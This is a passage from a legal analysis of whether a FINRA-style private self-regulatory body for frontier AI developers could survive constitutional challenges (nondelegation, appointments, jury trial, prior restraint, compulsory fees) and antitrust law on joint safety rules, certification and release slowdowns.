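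HISA remains in force in most of the country because the Fifth Circuit suspended its own decision. FBT Gibbons reported that litigation has kept the Authority from enforcing it in Louisiana and West Virginia. Racing can cope with this, though imperfectly, because each race happens in one place. An AI body could not work state by state, because a model released in Texas is available everywhere else within minutes.

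### Alpine and the power to expel

The D.C. Circuit addressed the same problem but considered only one penalty in one case. Alpine Securities, the broker in the fee case, had asked the courts to stop FINRA's entire expedited proceeding, which could have led to the firm's expulsion before any SEC review.

In November 2024 Judge Patricia Millett, writing for the majority, barred FINRA only from expelling Alpine before the SEC had had a chance to review the expulsion. She concluded that Alpine would probably win on this point under the private nondelegation doctrine, because FINRA would otherwise have been deciding, without any official's approval, who could work in a federally regulated industry. The SEC could have postponed the expulsion but did not have to, and Alpine might have had no business left to save by the time the SEC finished its review.

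The majority let the hearing go ahead because Alpine had not shown that taking part would cause it irreparable harm. It therefore did not decide whether FINRA may investigate, prosecute and judge its members, or whether a smaller penalty may take effect before the SEC reviews it. Its ruling on expulsion was only preliminary. Alpine asked the Supreme Court to review the case, and the Court declined in June 2025.

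Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the entire expedited case. He thought FINRA's staff and hearing officers were using executive power when they prosecuted and judged Alpine, and that people outside the government may not use that power without much closer supervision. His view is close to Duncan's view of the horse racing authority, and it would threaten most of FINRA's disciplinary work. Under Millett's narrower ruling, FINRA can keep its procedure if it delays expulsions until the SEC has reviewed them.

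### A testing rule

An AI body could write binding rules if an agency had to approve each one and could change it for any reason. Thomas's design comes close, but it would limit the subjects on which the agency could edit rules. If the agency could neither edit a rule on a protected subject nor reject it as bad policy, Congress would be repeating the mistake it made in 2020. The agency should at least be able to reject any rule it thinks unwise.

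The faster track that Thomas wants for benchmarks carries more risk. Under HISA, no rule takes effect until the FTC approves it, and the courts relied on that. If an AI body could introduce a harder biological-risk test at once, as FINRA can with minor changes, a developer could complain that for up to two months it had to obey a private rule that no official had accepted. The complaint might fail, because the securities industry has operated under such rules for decades. The agency could more safely approve a list of tests in advance and let the body switch between them.

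Congress could also count the agency's silence as approval after a short deadline. The FCC's rules treat the telephone fund's figures as approved after 14 days of silence, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement. Judges may be less willing to accept silence as approval when the private body is making safety policy.

The approval requirement should cause little delay. HISA limits the wait to 60 days from publication, and an AI agency with enough staff could work faster. Developers would still have to pass the old test in the meantime.

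The industry's seats on the board raise a separate problem under *Carter Coal*. The horsemen also argued that HISA let self-interested people regulate their competitors. They lost on this point, partly because the Act bars anyone with a financial interest in the horses it covers from the Authority's board. An AI body could hardly adopt such a rule, since Thomas's board, like FINRA's, has seats for the industry. It would have to rely on *Adkins*, where coal producers held most of the seats on the boards but an agency made the decision.

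### A blocked release

Suppose the body's examiners discover that a developer is about to launch a model with half of its biological-risk tests unfinished. If the body itself ordered the developer to wait, the developer would lose money from the first day, without any government official having approved the order. The Fifth Circuit would probably strike down that power. The Sixth Circuit might accept it if the agency had written the rules for such orders and could cancel one quickly, though that court's 2025 ruling leaves the developer free to challenge a particular order. A small company with one model could also argue that the order would put it out of business before any official reviewed the order, much as Alpine argued about expulsion.

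To be safe, the body should recommend the block and an agency official should issue it, roughly as the Cato Institute and Thomas's July design propose. Certificates would raise the same problem. If developers needed the body's certificate to release a model lawfully, the body could block a release by not issuing one, so the agency would need the power to grant the certificate itself.

How long the official would take depends on what the body has found. An official could compare a list of required tests with the developer's records in a day. Judging whether a finished test shows that a model is dangerous could take weeks, and CAISI might have to repeat the test with its own experts. CAISI could instead sign whatever the body sent. The courts in the HISA cases looked mainly at what the statute allows the FTC to do, not at how carefully its officials review each case, so approval without careful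 review might well survive a facial challenge. It would be easier to attack in a case about one particular order.

Congress could relieve much of this pressure by imposing a waiting period itself. Hassabis wants developers to submit models up to thirty days before release. If a statute banned release for thirty days after submission, the private body would not need the power to order a delay, and the agency would have a month to act on the body's recommendation. Safe models would have to wait too, unless the agency cleared them early. The waiting period would not help with a model that turned out to be dangerous after its release, so an official would have to be on call for those cases.

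### An expelled developer

If every frontier developer had to be a member, expelling one would force it out of the industry, as expulsion from FINRA would have done to Alpine. Under Millett's ruling, the agency would have to review the expulsion before it took effect. Duncan and Walker would want the government involved earlier, when the body investigates and brings charges.

Prior review would make little practical difference to an expulsion, which is a punishment for what a company has already done. If one of the company's models is dangerous now, the agency can block that model while the larger case continues. Congress should also say what happens to the company's existing customers during the review, since they could leave a developer facing expulsion long before any official has decided.

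### The investigation itself

The Fifth Circuit's approach would slow an AI body most in its everyday work. Duncan counts each investigation, subpoena and search as a use of government power, and Thomas wants examiners to audit developers' work at every stage. If CAISI had to approve every request for records, it would need many of the staff that an SRO is supposed to make unnecessary.

Membership would not solve this. People in racing also agree to cooperate with investigations when they register, but they must register to work. The Fifth Circuit treated that agreement as a burden that gave them the right to sue.

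The FTC's rule of December 2025 suggests a compromise in which the body could carry out routine inspections by itself but would need permission to issue a subpoena or bring a suit. Congress should put any such requirement in the statute, because Duncan objects to the FTC's version on the ground that an agency cannot change how Congress has divided powers. The statute could also have the agency approve a yearly inspection plan for each developer, and the paperwork would be manageable with only a dozen developers. Approving yearly plans might not satisfy Duncan, though, if examiners could still choose on their own to search a particular office.

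Settlements need a similar provision. Most FINRA cases end in settlement, and Duncan points to these as cases where no official ever checks the private body's work. He contrasts HISA with the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf but allows the government to take over the suit, dismiss it or veto a settlement. An AI agency with those powers could review the half-tested model developer's proposed settlement in a few days, and the developer would then have a settlement signed by a public official.

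## Whether appointments, jury-trial and speech rights would defeat the body

Even if an agency had the last word on an AI body's rules and penalties, a developer could still argue that the body's governors lack valid appointments, that only a jury can make a developer pay a fine, or that the government may not require approval before a company publishes a model. Judges have mostly rejected the appointments argument so far and have avoided deciding the jury argument. They have said very little about the speech argument.

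### Whether the body is part of the government

Under the Appointments Clause, the president appoints the most senior federal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lower-ranking ones, called inferior officers. No government official chooses FINRA's governors or the people who run its hearings, so their appointments would probably violate the clause if FINRA were part of the government.

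Congress cannot avoid the Appointments Clause just by calling a body private. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a free-speech case, the Supreme Court held that the passenger railway Amtrak was part of the government, although the law that set it up said otherwise. Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to pursue government objectives, and the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

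The board that oversees auditors, the PCAOB, is public for similar reasons. Congress created it, and the SEC appoints its five members. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), both sides accepted that the board was part of the government. The Supreme Court held that the SEC could appoint the members but that Congress had made them too hard to remove. The SEC could dismiss them only for good cause, and the president faced the same limit in dismissing SEC commissioners. The Court struck down the good-cause protection for board members and let the board keep operating.

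The Fifth Circuit's June 2026 decision concludes, in its part on appointments, that horse racing's Authority is private. Judge Duncan noted that the Authority became a Delaware corporation shortly before Congress passed HISA, and that its own nominating committee picks its board. He also found that it exists to deal with doping and safety in racing, not to further government objectives. That finding is hard to accept, because Congress gave the Authority a federal programme to run. Still, government officials appoint nobody at the Authority, whereas they appoint most of Amtrak's directors and all members of the auditors' board.

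Gulf Coast Racing, which raised the appointments claim, wanted the court to look at the directors' powers instead. Inside the government, someone with a lasting position and significant authority counts as an officer, and a 2007 Justice Department opinion argued that the same test should apply to private people. Duncan replied that only the Supreme Court could replace *Lebron* with that test. Gulf Coast also warned that under *Lebron* Congress could hand all executive power to a private company, but Duncan thought the private nondelegation doctrine would prevent that.

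On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell, of the federal trial court in Washington, also held that FINRA is private. She dismissed the suit that Alpine Securities had brought in 2022, ruling for FINRA on seven of the eight claims, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. In *Kim v. FINRA*, another judge of that court had refused to stop a FINRA case. Carlton Fields' *FINRA's Sky Isn't Falling Just Yet* gives that judge's reasons: public officials do not appoint FINRA's board, FINRA funds itself, and no agency compels it to act. The last reason is doubtful, because FINRA has a legal duty to enforce its rules.

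Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. The D.C. Circuit did not decide the appointments question when it ruled on Alpine's expulsion in 2024, but it may do so in another broker's case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, for which it had not scheduled argument as of 22 July. In a brief supporting the broker, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which promotes free markets, argues that FINRA is a government agency because Congress requires it to apply federal law, the SEC can rewrite any of its rules, and FINRA can end a broker's career. The brief adds that FINRA's hearing officers closely resemble the SEC's in-house judges, whom the Supreme Court declared to be officers of the United States in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018).

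The brief quotes *Lebron*'s statement that the government cannot escape the Constitution "by simply resorting to the corporate form", but it does not apply *Lebron*'s test. Its argument about *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) is more troubling for an AI body. *Slaughter* overruled a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. The brief argues that if Congress may give an agency's powers to a non-profit corporation, it could rebuild those agencies outside the president's control. The foundation imagines a "Federal Trade Corporation" whose licence every business would need to trade across state lines.

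Thomas's AI body somewhat resembles that corporation, because Thomas responded to *Slaughter* by relying on a private board for the system's independence. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) applies the foundation's argument directly to AI and concludes that "the presidency can't be privatized". No court appears to have accepted the argument.

An AI body's lawyers would still have to stress how closely the agency controls the body when answering a nondelegation claim, and how separate the two are when answering an appointments claim. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes this as a dilemma with "no comfortable answer" for FINRA. The arguments are compatible as long as courts follow *Lebron* the way Duncan did, since an agency can control what a body does without choosing who runs it. But in a 2015 case about Amtrak, the Supreme Court also gave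 weight to the "practical reality of federal control and supervision". If an agency rewrote the body's rules, approved its inspection plans and signed its settlements, a court might decide that the body had become public.

Congress could improve the body's odds by recognizing an existing corporation, as it did in horse racing. The Frontier Model Forum would qualify, and so would SAFA if it launched first. Congress should probably also drop the veto that Thomas would give the agency over new independent governors. Although a veto is not an appointment, it would give the government a say in choosing the board, which it doesn't have in racing. The body could survive a nondelegation claim without the veto, since Duncan upheld the Authority's power to write rules even though the FTC neither appoints its board nor approves its budget.

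### Fines without a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury "in Suits at common law", roughly the claims that English law courts heard in the 18th century. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC had used an in-house judge to fine a hedge-fund manager for fraud. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury because the charge closely resembled common-law fraud and because only law courts had historically imposed fines meant to punish. Congress may leave matters of "public rights", such as patents, to an agency, but the Court held that this exception did not cover the case. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Court declined to rule on delegation or on how the SEC's judges can be removed.

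FINRA says *Jarkesy* does not apply to it because brokers agree to its procedures when they join, much as New York traders agreed to theirs in the 1790s. The Sixth Circuit's *Smith v. SEC* (2026) casts doubt on that defence. Eric Smith controlled a brokerage firm but never registered with FINRA. He raised $130,000 from four investors while the firm was selling bonds with misleading documents he had prepared. FINRA ordered him to repay the money and barred him from working with any of its members. Ryan, whose article puts the loss of jury trials first among its constitutional concerns, argued Smith's appeal.

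Smith lost because he had never raised the jury claim before the SEC. But two of the three judges wrote that he "may well have been entitled to a jury trial" if he had. They treated the repayment order as a legal remedy, since FINRA apparently could not trace the investors' money and wanted Smith to pay from his own. They also relied on FINRA's concession, made in answer to Smith's nondelegation claim, that it acts only as an aid to the SEC. Smith then dropped that claim. If FINRA only assists, the SEC is imposing the penalty without a jury, as it did in *Jarkesy*. An AI body would face the same problem, because the more decisions the agency made, the more the body's fines would look like the SEC's.

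Smith had not joined FINRA, but one of the judges, Eric Murphy, doubted that even members really consent. A business can choose to give up its right to a jury by signing an arbitration contract, but brokers have no such choice if they want to stay in business. Murphy asked whether Congress may make people give up constitutional rights as a condition of running a business, and left the question open. The third judge, Rachel Bloomekatz, objected to discussing a claim that the court had no power to decide. The comments do not bind later courts, but other litigants will quote them.

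An AI developer would have a stronger claim than a broker on this point, because FINRA can cite more than two centuries of self-regulation in its industry, while an AI body would have almost no history. Thomas's statute would also make membership compulsory from the first day.

The developer's claim to a jury trial would be weaker if the charge did not derive from the common law. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury. *Jarkesy* left that decision standing, because the safety rules resembled a building code more than a law against fraud. A rule that developers must finish certain biological-risk tests before release also looks like a building code. But Google's plan relies on developers attesting that they have followed their own frameworks, and a charge of false attestation would look much more like fraud. A statute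 that punished developers for skipping tests, rather than for false attestation, would therefore be easier to defend.

### When a developer could sue, and over what

Frank Black's case shows how long a person may wait for a court to consider these claims. FINRA charged Black and his brokerage firm in 2015, and a panel fined them $243,000 and barred him for life. FINRA's appeals committee reduced the fines to $146,000. The SEC lifted the bar, cut the fines to $73,500 and sent part of the case back to FINRA in December 2023, more than four years after Black appealed to it.

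Black sued FINRA and the SEC in October 2023, raising appointments, nondelegation and jury claims. The Supreme Court had held in *Axon v. FTC* (2023) that people can sometimes bring such claims while an agency's case is still running, because having to go through an illegitimate proceeding is itself an injury. But in *Black v. SEC*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026, because the SEC had finished with Black's case eight days earlier, leaving no proceeding to stop, and Black's claims were already before the Fourth Circuit. The judge nonetheless found Justin Walker's opinion against FINRA in the Alpine case persuasive. Black could not get damages either, since courts give FINRA absolute immunity for its work as a regulator. If Congress gave an AI body the same immunity, a developer it wrongly delayed could not recover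 its lost sales.

Judges disagree about whether a jury claim can be brought this early. The North Carolina judge thought it could. Howell sent Alpine's jury claim to a federal appeals court without deciding it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). A Colorado judge also refused to hear a jury claim from Matthias O'Meara, a municipal bond adviser. If the North Carolina judge is right, a developer could challenge an AI body's first fine before the hearing began, and might delay enforcement for months or years.

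O'Meara's case is against the SEC, not FINRA, but it matters for an AI body because it concerns a bar from the industry rather than a fine. After a federal court ordered O'Meara and his firm to pay about $500,000, the SEC opened an in-house case to decide whether to bar him for life. The Colorado judge held that an agency may decide whether to impose a bar because bars concern public rights. O'Meara appealed to the Tenth Circuit, where Pacific Legal Foundation's *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2026) argues that the SEC cannot avoid a jury by splitting its case in two. The appeal was still active in the spring.

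A Washington judge took the same view of industry bars in January, in *Sztrom v. SEC*, distinguishing them from the fraud penalties in *Jarkesy* (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). *Sztrom* is also going to appeal, according to Venable's *Federal Court Upholds SEC's Ability to Pursue Industry Bars* (2026).

If these rulings stand, the jury right would do little to weaken an AI body's most important power, which is to keep a half-tested model off the market. Such a decision is closer to a bar than to a fine, so an agency could probably make it without a jury. Congress could then require the agency to sue in federal court for any large fine, which would be a small addition to Thomas's July design. *Between Contract and Command*, an article in the Wayne Law Review, would instead have the SEC or a federal court consider FINRA's most severe penalties afresh. That would help with fairness but would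 not provide a jury trial. Going to court would also take time, and a jury might not decide on the fine until the model was obsolete.

### Approval before release

Howell also dismissed a First Amendment claim by Alpine, but a ruling about a stockbroker offers little guidance on companies whose products generate text and code. A developer that had to pass tests before releasing a model could argue that the requirement is a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they publish. Courts presume such rules are unconstitutional. No court appears to have decided whether a compulsory safety test for AI models is a prior restraint.

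The developer would first have to show that releasing a model is a form of speech. The closest precedents concern encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but accepted that the government may have reasons to regulate what the code does. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as ideas, so the comparison is weaker. A developer that publishes its weights for others to study would still have a better claim than one that only sells access to a model on its own servers.

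Much would also depend on what the tests measure. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen mostly measures capability, so it would be far easier to defend than a rule about which political opinions a model may express. The tests for deceptive capabilities that Hassabis wants would be safer in court if they measured whether a model hides its actions from its operators rather than whether its answers to the public are true.

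Congress could prepare for the possibility that a court treats releasing a model as speech. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) allowed film censors to run a licensing system only if they decided quickly and went to court to justify a ban. A fixed thirty-day wait would therefore be harder to defend under *Freedman* than under the nondelegation doctrine. Clearing safe models early would help, and the agency would have to ask a judge to extend any block beyond the thirty days. These safeguards would probably not save the system if the Supreme Court gave model weights the same protection as a newspaper. The government would then need strong evidence of danger for each model it wanted to stop.

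### Compulsory fees

Members might also object to paying for an organization whose views they oppose. In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a state bar may spend compulsory dues on regulating lawyers and improving legal services, but not on unrelated political causes. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), it held that public employees who do not join a union cannot be required to pay it anything. *Janus* overruled the precedent on which *Keller* had relied, but the Court has not overruled *Keller*.

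A developer could cite *Janus* to challenge compulsory fees, but the Court reasoned there that a union bargaining with the government is always engaged in politics, and testing models for biological risks isn't political in that sense. Congress could remove most of the risk by forbidding the body to spend compulsory fees on lobbying. If the Frontier Model Forum became the SRO, it would then have to pay for any policy advocacy from voluntary contributions. Thomas's levy on compute would spare most developers the fees, but sellers of compute could raise the same objection. No court appears to have applied *Keller* to a body like this.

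### A private board or an appointed one

Congress could also abandon the idea of a private body and copy the auditors' board by having the head of the supervising agency's department appoint all the governors. This would greatly weaken some of the objections but leave others unchanged.

| Issue | Members elect the industry governors | The department head appoints all the governors |
|---|---|---|
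| Appointments Clause | Satisfied while courts keep treating such bodies as private | Satisfied, if the department can overrule and remove the governors |
| Private nondelegation | An agency must control the rules and the serious penalties | Mostly falls away |
| Jury trial | Needed for fines that resemble common-law claims | The same |
| Approval before release | Open to challenge as a prior restraint | The same |
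| Compulsory fees | Should pay only for regulation | Can also pay for the body's own speech, as taxes do |
| Control by the president | Indirect, through the agency | Direct, through removal of the governors |

An appointed board could still pay well. Congress let the auditors' board offer salaries far above the federal scale, although that board is part of the government for constitutional purposes. The department head could also pick some governors from the industry. But the member companies could no longer elect them, and the president could have them dismissed for blocking a favoured company's model. No drafting can prevent that, because the accountability the Constitution requires would give the president control of the board.

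## Whether antitrust law lets rivals agree on safety rules

Keeping the government out would spare an industry body most of these constitutional challenges, but its members would still be competitors agreeing on how to run their businesses. Section 1 of the Sherman Act makes agreements in restraint of trade illegal. Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department can prosecute, and customers or rivals who lose money can sue for three times their loss. Section 1 covers only agreements, so a developer may hold back a model for six months on its own but could break the law by agreeing with a rival to do so.

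Judges mostly use one of two tests. Under the per se rule, they condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or cut output, without asking whether the agreements did any good. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices or making products worse. The defendants can then point to benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved them. Plaintiffs usually lose under the rule of reason, so the choice of test often decides the case.

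Courts now apply the rule of reason to genuine standard-setting, according to the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (*Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, 2026). To win against one of the roughly 600 private standards organizations in the United States, a plaintiff has to prove that the organization has market power and that its standard actually limits competition on price or quality. A body that covers a whole industry usually has market power, so a case against an AI body would mostly be about how its rules affected competition.

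| What the members do | Test a court would probably use | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about threats | Rule of reason | Low, if they keep prices and launch plans out of it |
| Write common safety tests | Rule of reason | Fairly low |
| Certify models or auditors | Rule of reason | Moderate, and higher if rivals decide individual cases |
| Refuse to deal with companies that have not joined or passed | Per se rule, if the members control something that rivals need | High |
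| Agree to delay releases | Possibly the per se rule | Highest |

### Warnings and common tests

When a developer warns its rivals about a prompt that gets models to help make a pathogen, nobody charges more or sells less as a result. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), the Supreme Court let flooring manufacturers pool figures on costs and past sales because they had not agreed on prices. But a developer that describes the dangerous abilities of its next model also shows its rivals what it is about to sell. The body's staff could reduce the risk of revealing commercial plans by collecting the warnings and passing on only what other developers need.

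Company lawyers have been more cautious than these cases seem to require, which can slow cooperation that a court would probably allow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, about distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. He said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to even discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

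*Eliason* (1980) is a good precedent for common tests. The National Sanitation Foundation, a private body, wrote standards for commercial refrigerators and refused to approve a design by the Eliason Corporation. The Sixth Circuit upheld the refusal. Manufacturers could use the standards to learn what to build before they put a product on sale, and states could use them as criteria for their own safety rules. The court held that a challenger had to show that the body had treated it worse than its competitors, or that the whole arrangement was plainly anticompetitive.

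By that reasoning, SAFA could refuse a certificate to a developer that had finished only half of its biological-risk tests, as long as it would refuse any other developer in the same position. Aidan Gomez's complaint about small developers would be hard to win because a test that costs every company $15 million applies to all of them equally, even though it hurts a small company more. Gomez would have a better case if a much cheaper test could find the same dangers and the large developers had rejected it.

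### Certificates in the hands of rivals

Courts are less forgiving when competitors use a safety standard against a particular company. The American Gas Association twice tested a ceramic gas heater made by Radiant Burners and both times refused it a seal of approval. Gas companies then would not supply gas for it. Radiant Burners claimed that its heater was safer and more efficient than some the association had approved, and that competitors had influenced the tests. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that such a boycott, if the company could prove it, was illegal regardless of its effect on the wider public. Hovenkamp considers this close to a per se rule, and thinks courts have become more tolerant since.

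*Hydrolevel* (1982) involved a subtler abuse. Hydrolevel sold a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and his colleagues drafted a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the subcommittee's chairman wrote a reply suggesting they were unsafe. The manufacturer's salespeople then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had gained nothing and its leaders had not approved the reply.

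In *Allied Tube* (1988), the National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Steel manufacturers and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and told them where to sit and how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had followed the association's rules, and they argued that they were only trying to influence the many governments that copy the code into law. The Supreme Court refused to grant them antitrust immunity on that ground, because they had an economic interest in the outcome and had corrupted a private process.

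SAFA could easily face similar problems. If Google employees sat on the panel that decided whether Cohere had completed enough tests, and the panel said no, Cohere's lawyers would cite *Hydrolevel*. SAFA's own staff should therefore decide on individual models, give written reasons, and allow appeals to people who do not work for a competitor.

Open-weight developers could have a claim like that of the plastic-conduit makers. Suppose SAFA required every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release. No open-weight developer could comply, because it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. A court might well accept the rule's plausible safety reason. But the founders mostly sell access to closed models, and they reportedly do not expect many open-source developers in the first round. The founders would need good evidence that they had considered milder rules, such as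 stricter tests before release.

### Refusing to deal with outsiders

A certificate matters most when a company cannot do business without it, and courts will also look hardest at it then. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out much of the computing power that AI companies use. If they agreed through SAFA to host only models it had certified, their position would be much like that of the gas companies in *Radiant Burners*. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court limited the per se rule for boycotts mainly to cases where the boycotters have market power or control something that competitors need. Access to large clouds may well be something that competitors need.

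Members face less antitrust risk when they agree about their own conduct. Hovenkamp thinks they could agree not to deploy or use a product that the body had found unsafe, and notes that insurers sometimes refuse to insure products that don't meet a standard. The agreement should depend on test results rather than SAFA membership, so outsiders should be able to have their models tested on the same terms as members. A cloud company that decided on its own to reject untested models would face little antitrust risk.

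Joint punishment is hard to defend even when the target has behaved badly. In the 1930s, a guild of dress designers organized a boycott of shops that sold copies of its members' designs. More than 12,000 retailers had signed agreements to cooperate, and the guild ran its own tribunals and fined its members. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal and that the wrongfulness of copying did not excuse it. AI companies that jointly cut off customers they suspected of distillation would have a better reason, since distillation can strip out a model's safeguards. But they would still be privately policing others' conduct, which was one of the Court's objections to the guild.

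### Agreeing to wait

The largest obstacle to a joint slowdown is *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society forbade its members to compete on price before a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The justices wrote that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". The main argument for an AI self-regulatory body, that competition makes developers skimp on safety, has the same structure as the engineers' argument.

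In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing not to compete on pollution controls. The companies had allegedly shared their patents on the equipment and coordinated when to install it. For example, the department alleged that in 1961 they delayed fitting a device that reduced engine fumes to cars sold outside California, although they could have fitted it a year earlier. Hovenkamp cites the case as evidence that courts have not generally supported naked agreements to restrain innovation. The case is weaker evidence than this suggests, because the companies settled without admitting anything and the judge only approved the settlement. The carmakers also allegedly delayed a safety improvement, whereas AI companies would delay products until they were safer. That difference might make a prosecutor less eager to sue, but it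 gives the AI companies no clear defence under *Professional Engineers*.

The broadcasters' advertising code shows how a rule that seems good for the public can fail an antitrust challenge. The National Association of Broadcasters limited how many minutes of commercials its members showed each hour, and forbade advertising more than one product in a commercial shorter than a minute. The Justice Department argued that this forced advertisers to buy more airtime than they wanted. In 1982 a federal judge in Washington held the one-product rule illegal per se, but held that the time limits needed a trial. The association then settled and gave up the code, so the judge never decided whether viewers' interest in fewer commercials could have justified the time limits.

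A testing rule also delays releases, so a court would have to decide whether it was a standard or a pause. If SAFA required members to finish their biological-risk tests before release, a developer with a better safety team could get to market sooner. That advantage would disappear if SAFA told everyone to wait until March. A fixed thirty-day wait falls between the two. The companies could defend it if independent evaluators needed the time, but ninety days would be harder to justify if the evaluators had asked for thirty.

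To satisfy antitrust judges, the companies would also have to describe the benefits as benefits to competition. Customers cannot easily tell how safe a model is. A common test would let them compare models, so developers could compete on safety as well as on price and ability. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court took seriously a similar argument for dentists' restrictions on advertising that patients could not check. The argument works best for risks to a model's own users. If a model helped a terrorist start a pandemic, nearly all the victims would be bystanders, and preventing harm to bystanders is not a benefit to competition in any ordinary sense. The legal case for testing is therefore weakest for some of the worst dangers. Hovenkamp thinks a powerful enough threat might overcome the courts' usual hostility, but no developer could rely on that.

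On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged slowdown agreement. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei proposed in his essay that companies coordinate, and wrote that some conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day the company confirmed its talks with Anthropic and Google. The subscribers call the essay an offer and the reply an acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

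CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reported that the plaintiffs claim they were injured because slower development makes their subscriptions worth less. Both the alleged agreement and the injury look difficult to prove. Companies can discuss setting up a standards body without agreeing to slow down, and it would be hard to show what a subscriber would have received from a model that nobody released. The suit has consequences for SAFA even if it fails. The plaintiffs want a jury trial, an injunction and triple damages, and every public promise to coordinate gives later plaintiffs more to cite.

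### When regulation displaces antitrust

FINRA's members could hardly do business if every rule they agreed on exposed them to triple damages. Courts have protected them where federal regulation serves the same purpose as antitrust law, and set the limits of this protection in three securities cases.

In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange told its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Dallas dealer who did not belong to the exchange. It gave him no hearing and refused to explain its decision. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, holding that the securities laws displace antitrust law only as far as necessary to make the securities laws work. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision about Silver, so only a court could protect him from a boycott.

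The exchange won *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), although its members were fixing their commissions, which would normally be illegal per se. It won because the SEC had authority over commission rates and had been reviewing them for years, so a court that applied antitrust law might have forbidden what the SEC allowed. By the time of the decision, the SEC had ended most fixed commissions itself.

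*Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) went further, granting companies antitrust immunity even for conduct that may have broken the regulator's own rules. Investors accused ten investment banks of making customers who wanted shares in new technology companies promise to buy more later at higher prices. The SEC also disapproved of such deals. The Supreme Court still dismissed the suit, because the SEC supervised the banks' conduct and was using its powers, and because juries might mistakenly punish banks for similar conduct that the SEC permitted.

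SAFA could not use any of this, because no agency would have authority over its decisions. If it told members to stop dealing with a company, that company would be in Silver's position. White House encouragement would not help much either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of gasoline argued that federal officials knew of and approved their plan. The Supreme Court answered that only Congress could grant immunity. Connor Martin is probably right that Trump's signature on the Joint Commitment makes a suit by the federal government less likely, but the signature would not stop subscribers or competitors from suing.

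A supervised SRO would have a stronger antitrust defense, helped by the same agency control it needs to survive a nondelegation challenge. The defense would again be weakest where the agency stayed silent. If a testing rule took effect because CAISI missed a deadline, a plaintiff could argue that nobody had exercised the power that justified immunity in *Gordon*. Congress could avoid years of litigation by putting an express exemption in the statute and specifying which of the body's activities it covers. Thomas wants the statute to include such an exemption for safety coordination.

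### State supervision

A state can also shield private rule-makers from federal antitrust law, but it has to supervise them actively. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, and many left the business. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates gets no immunity unless the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of particular decisions, be able to veto or change them, and not be a competitor.

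California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, shows how this could apply to AI. In its early form, the bill would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. If developers controlled one of these bodies, the attorney general's one-time approval of its general plan would probably not count as active supervision. The attorney general would need to review decisions such as a refusal to certify a competitor's model. In *FTC v. Ticor* (1992), insurers lost their immunity because some states had let jointly set rates take effect without checking them.

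The state could avoid most of the antitrust problem by licensing only bodies that developers do not control. An independent laboratory's decision about which models pass is not an agreement between competitors, though developers could still violate antitrust law by agreeing to boycott any model the laboratory rejected. This assumes that Congress lets states regulate AI.

### The dispute over an exemption

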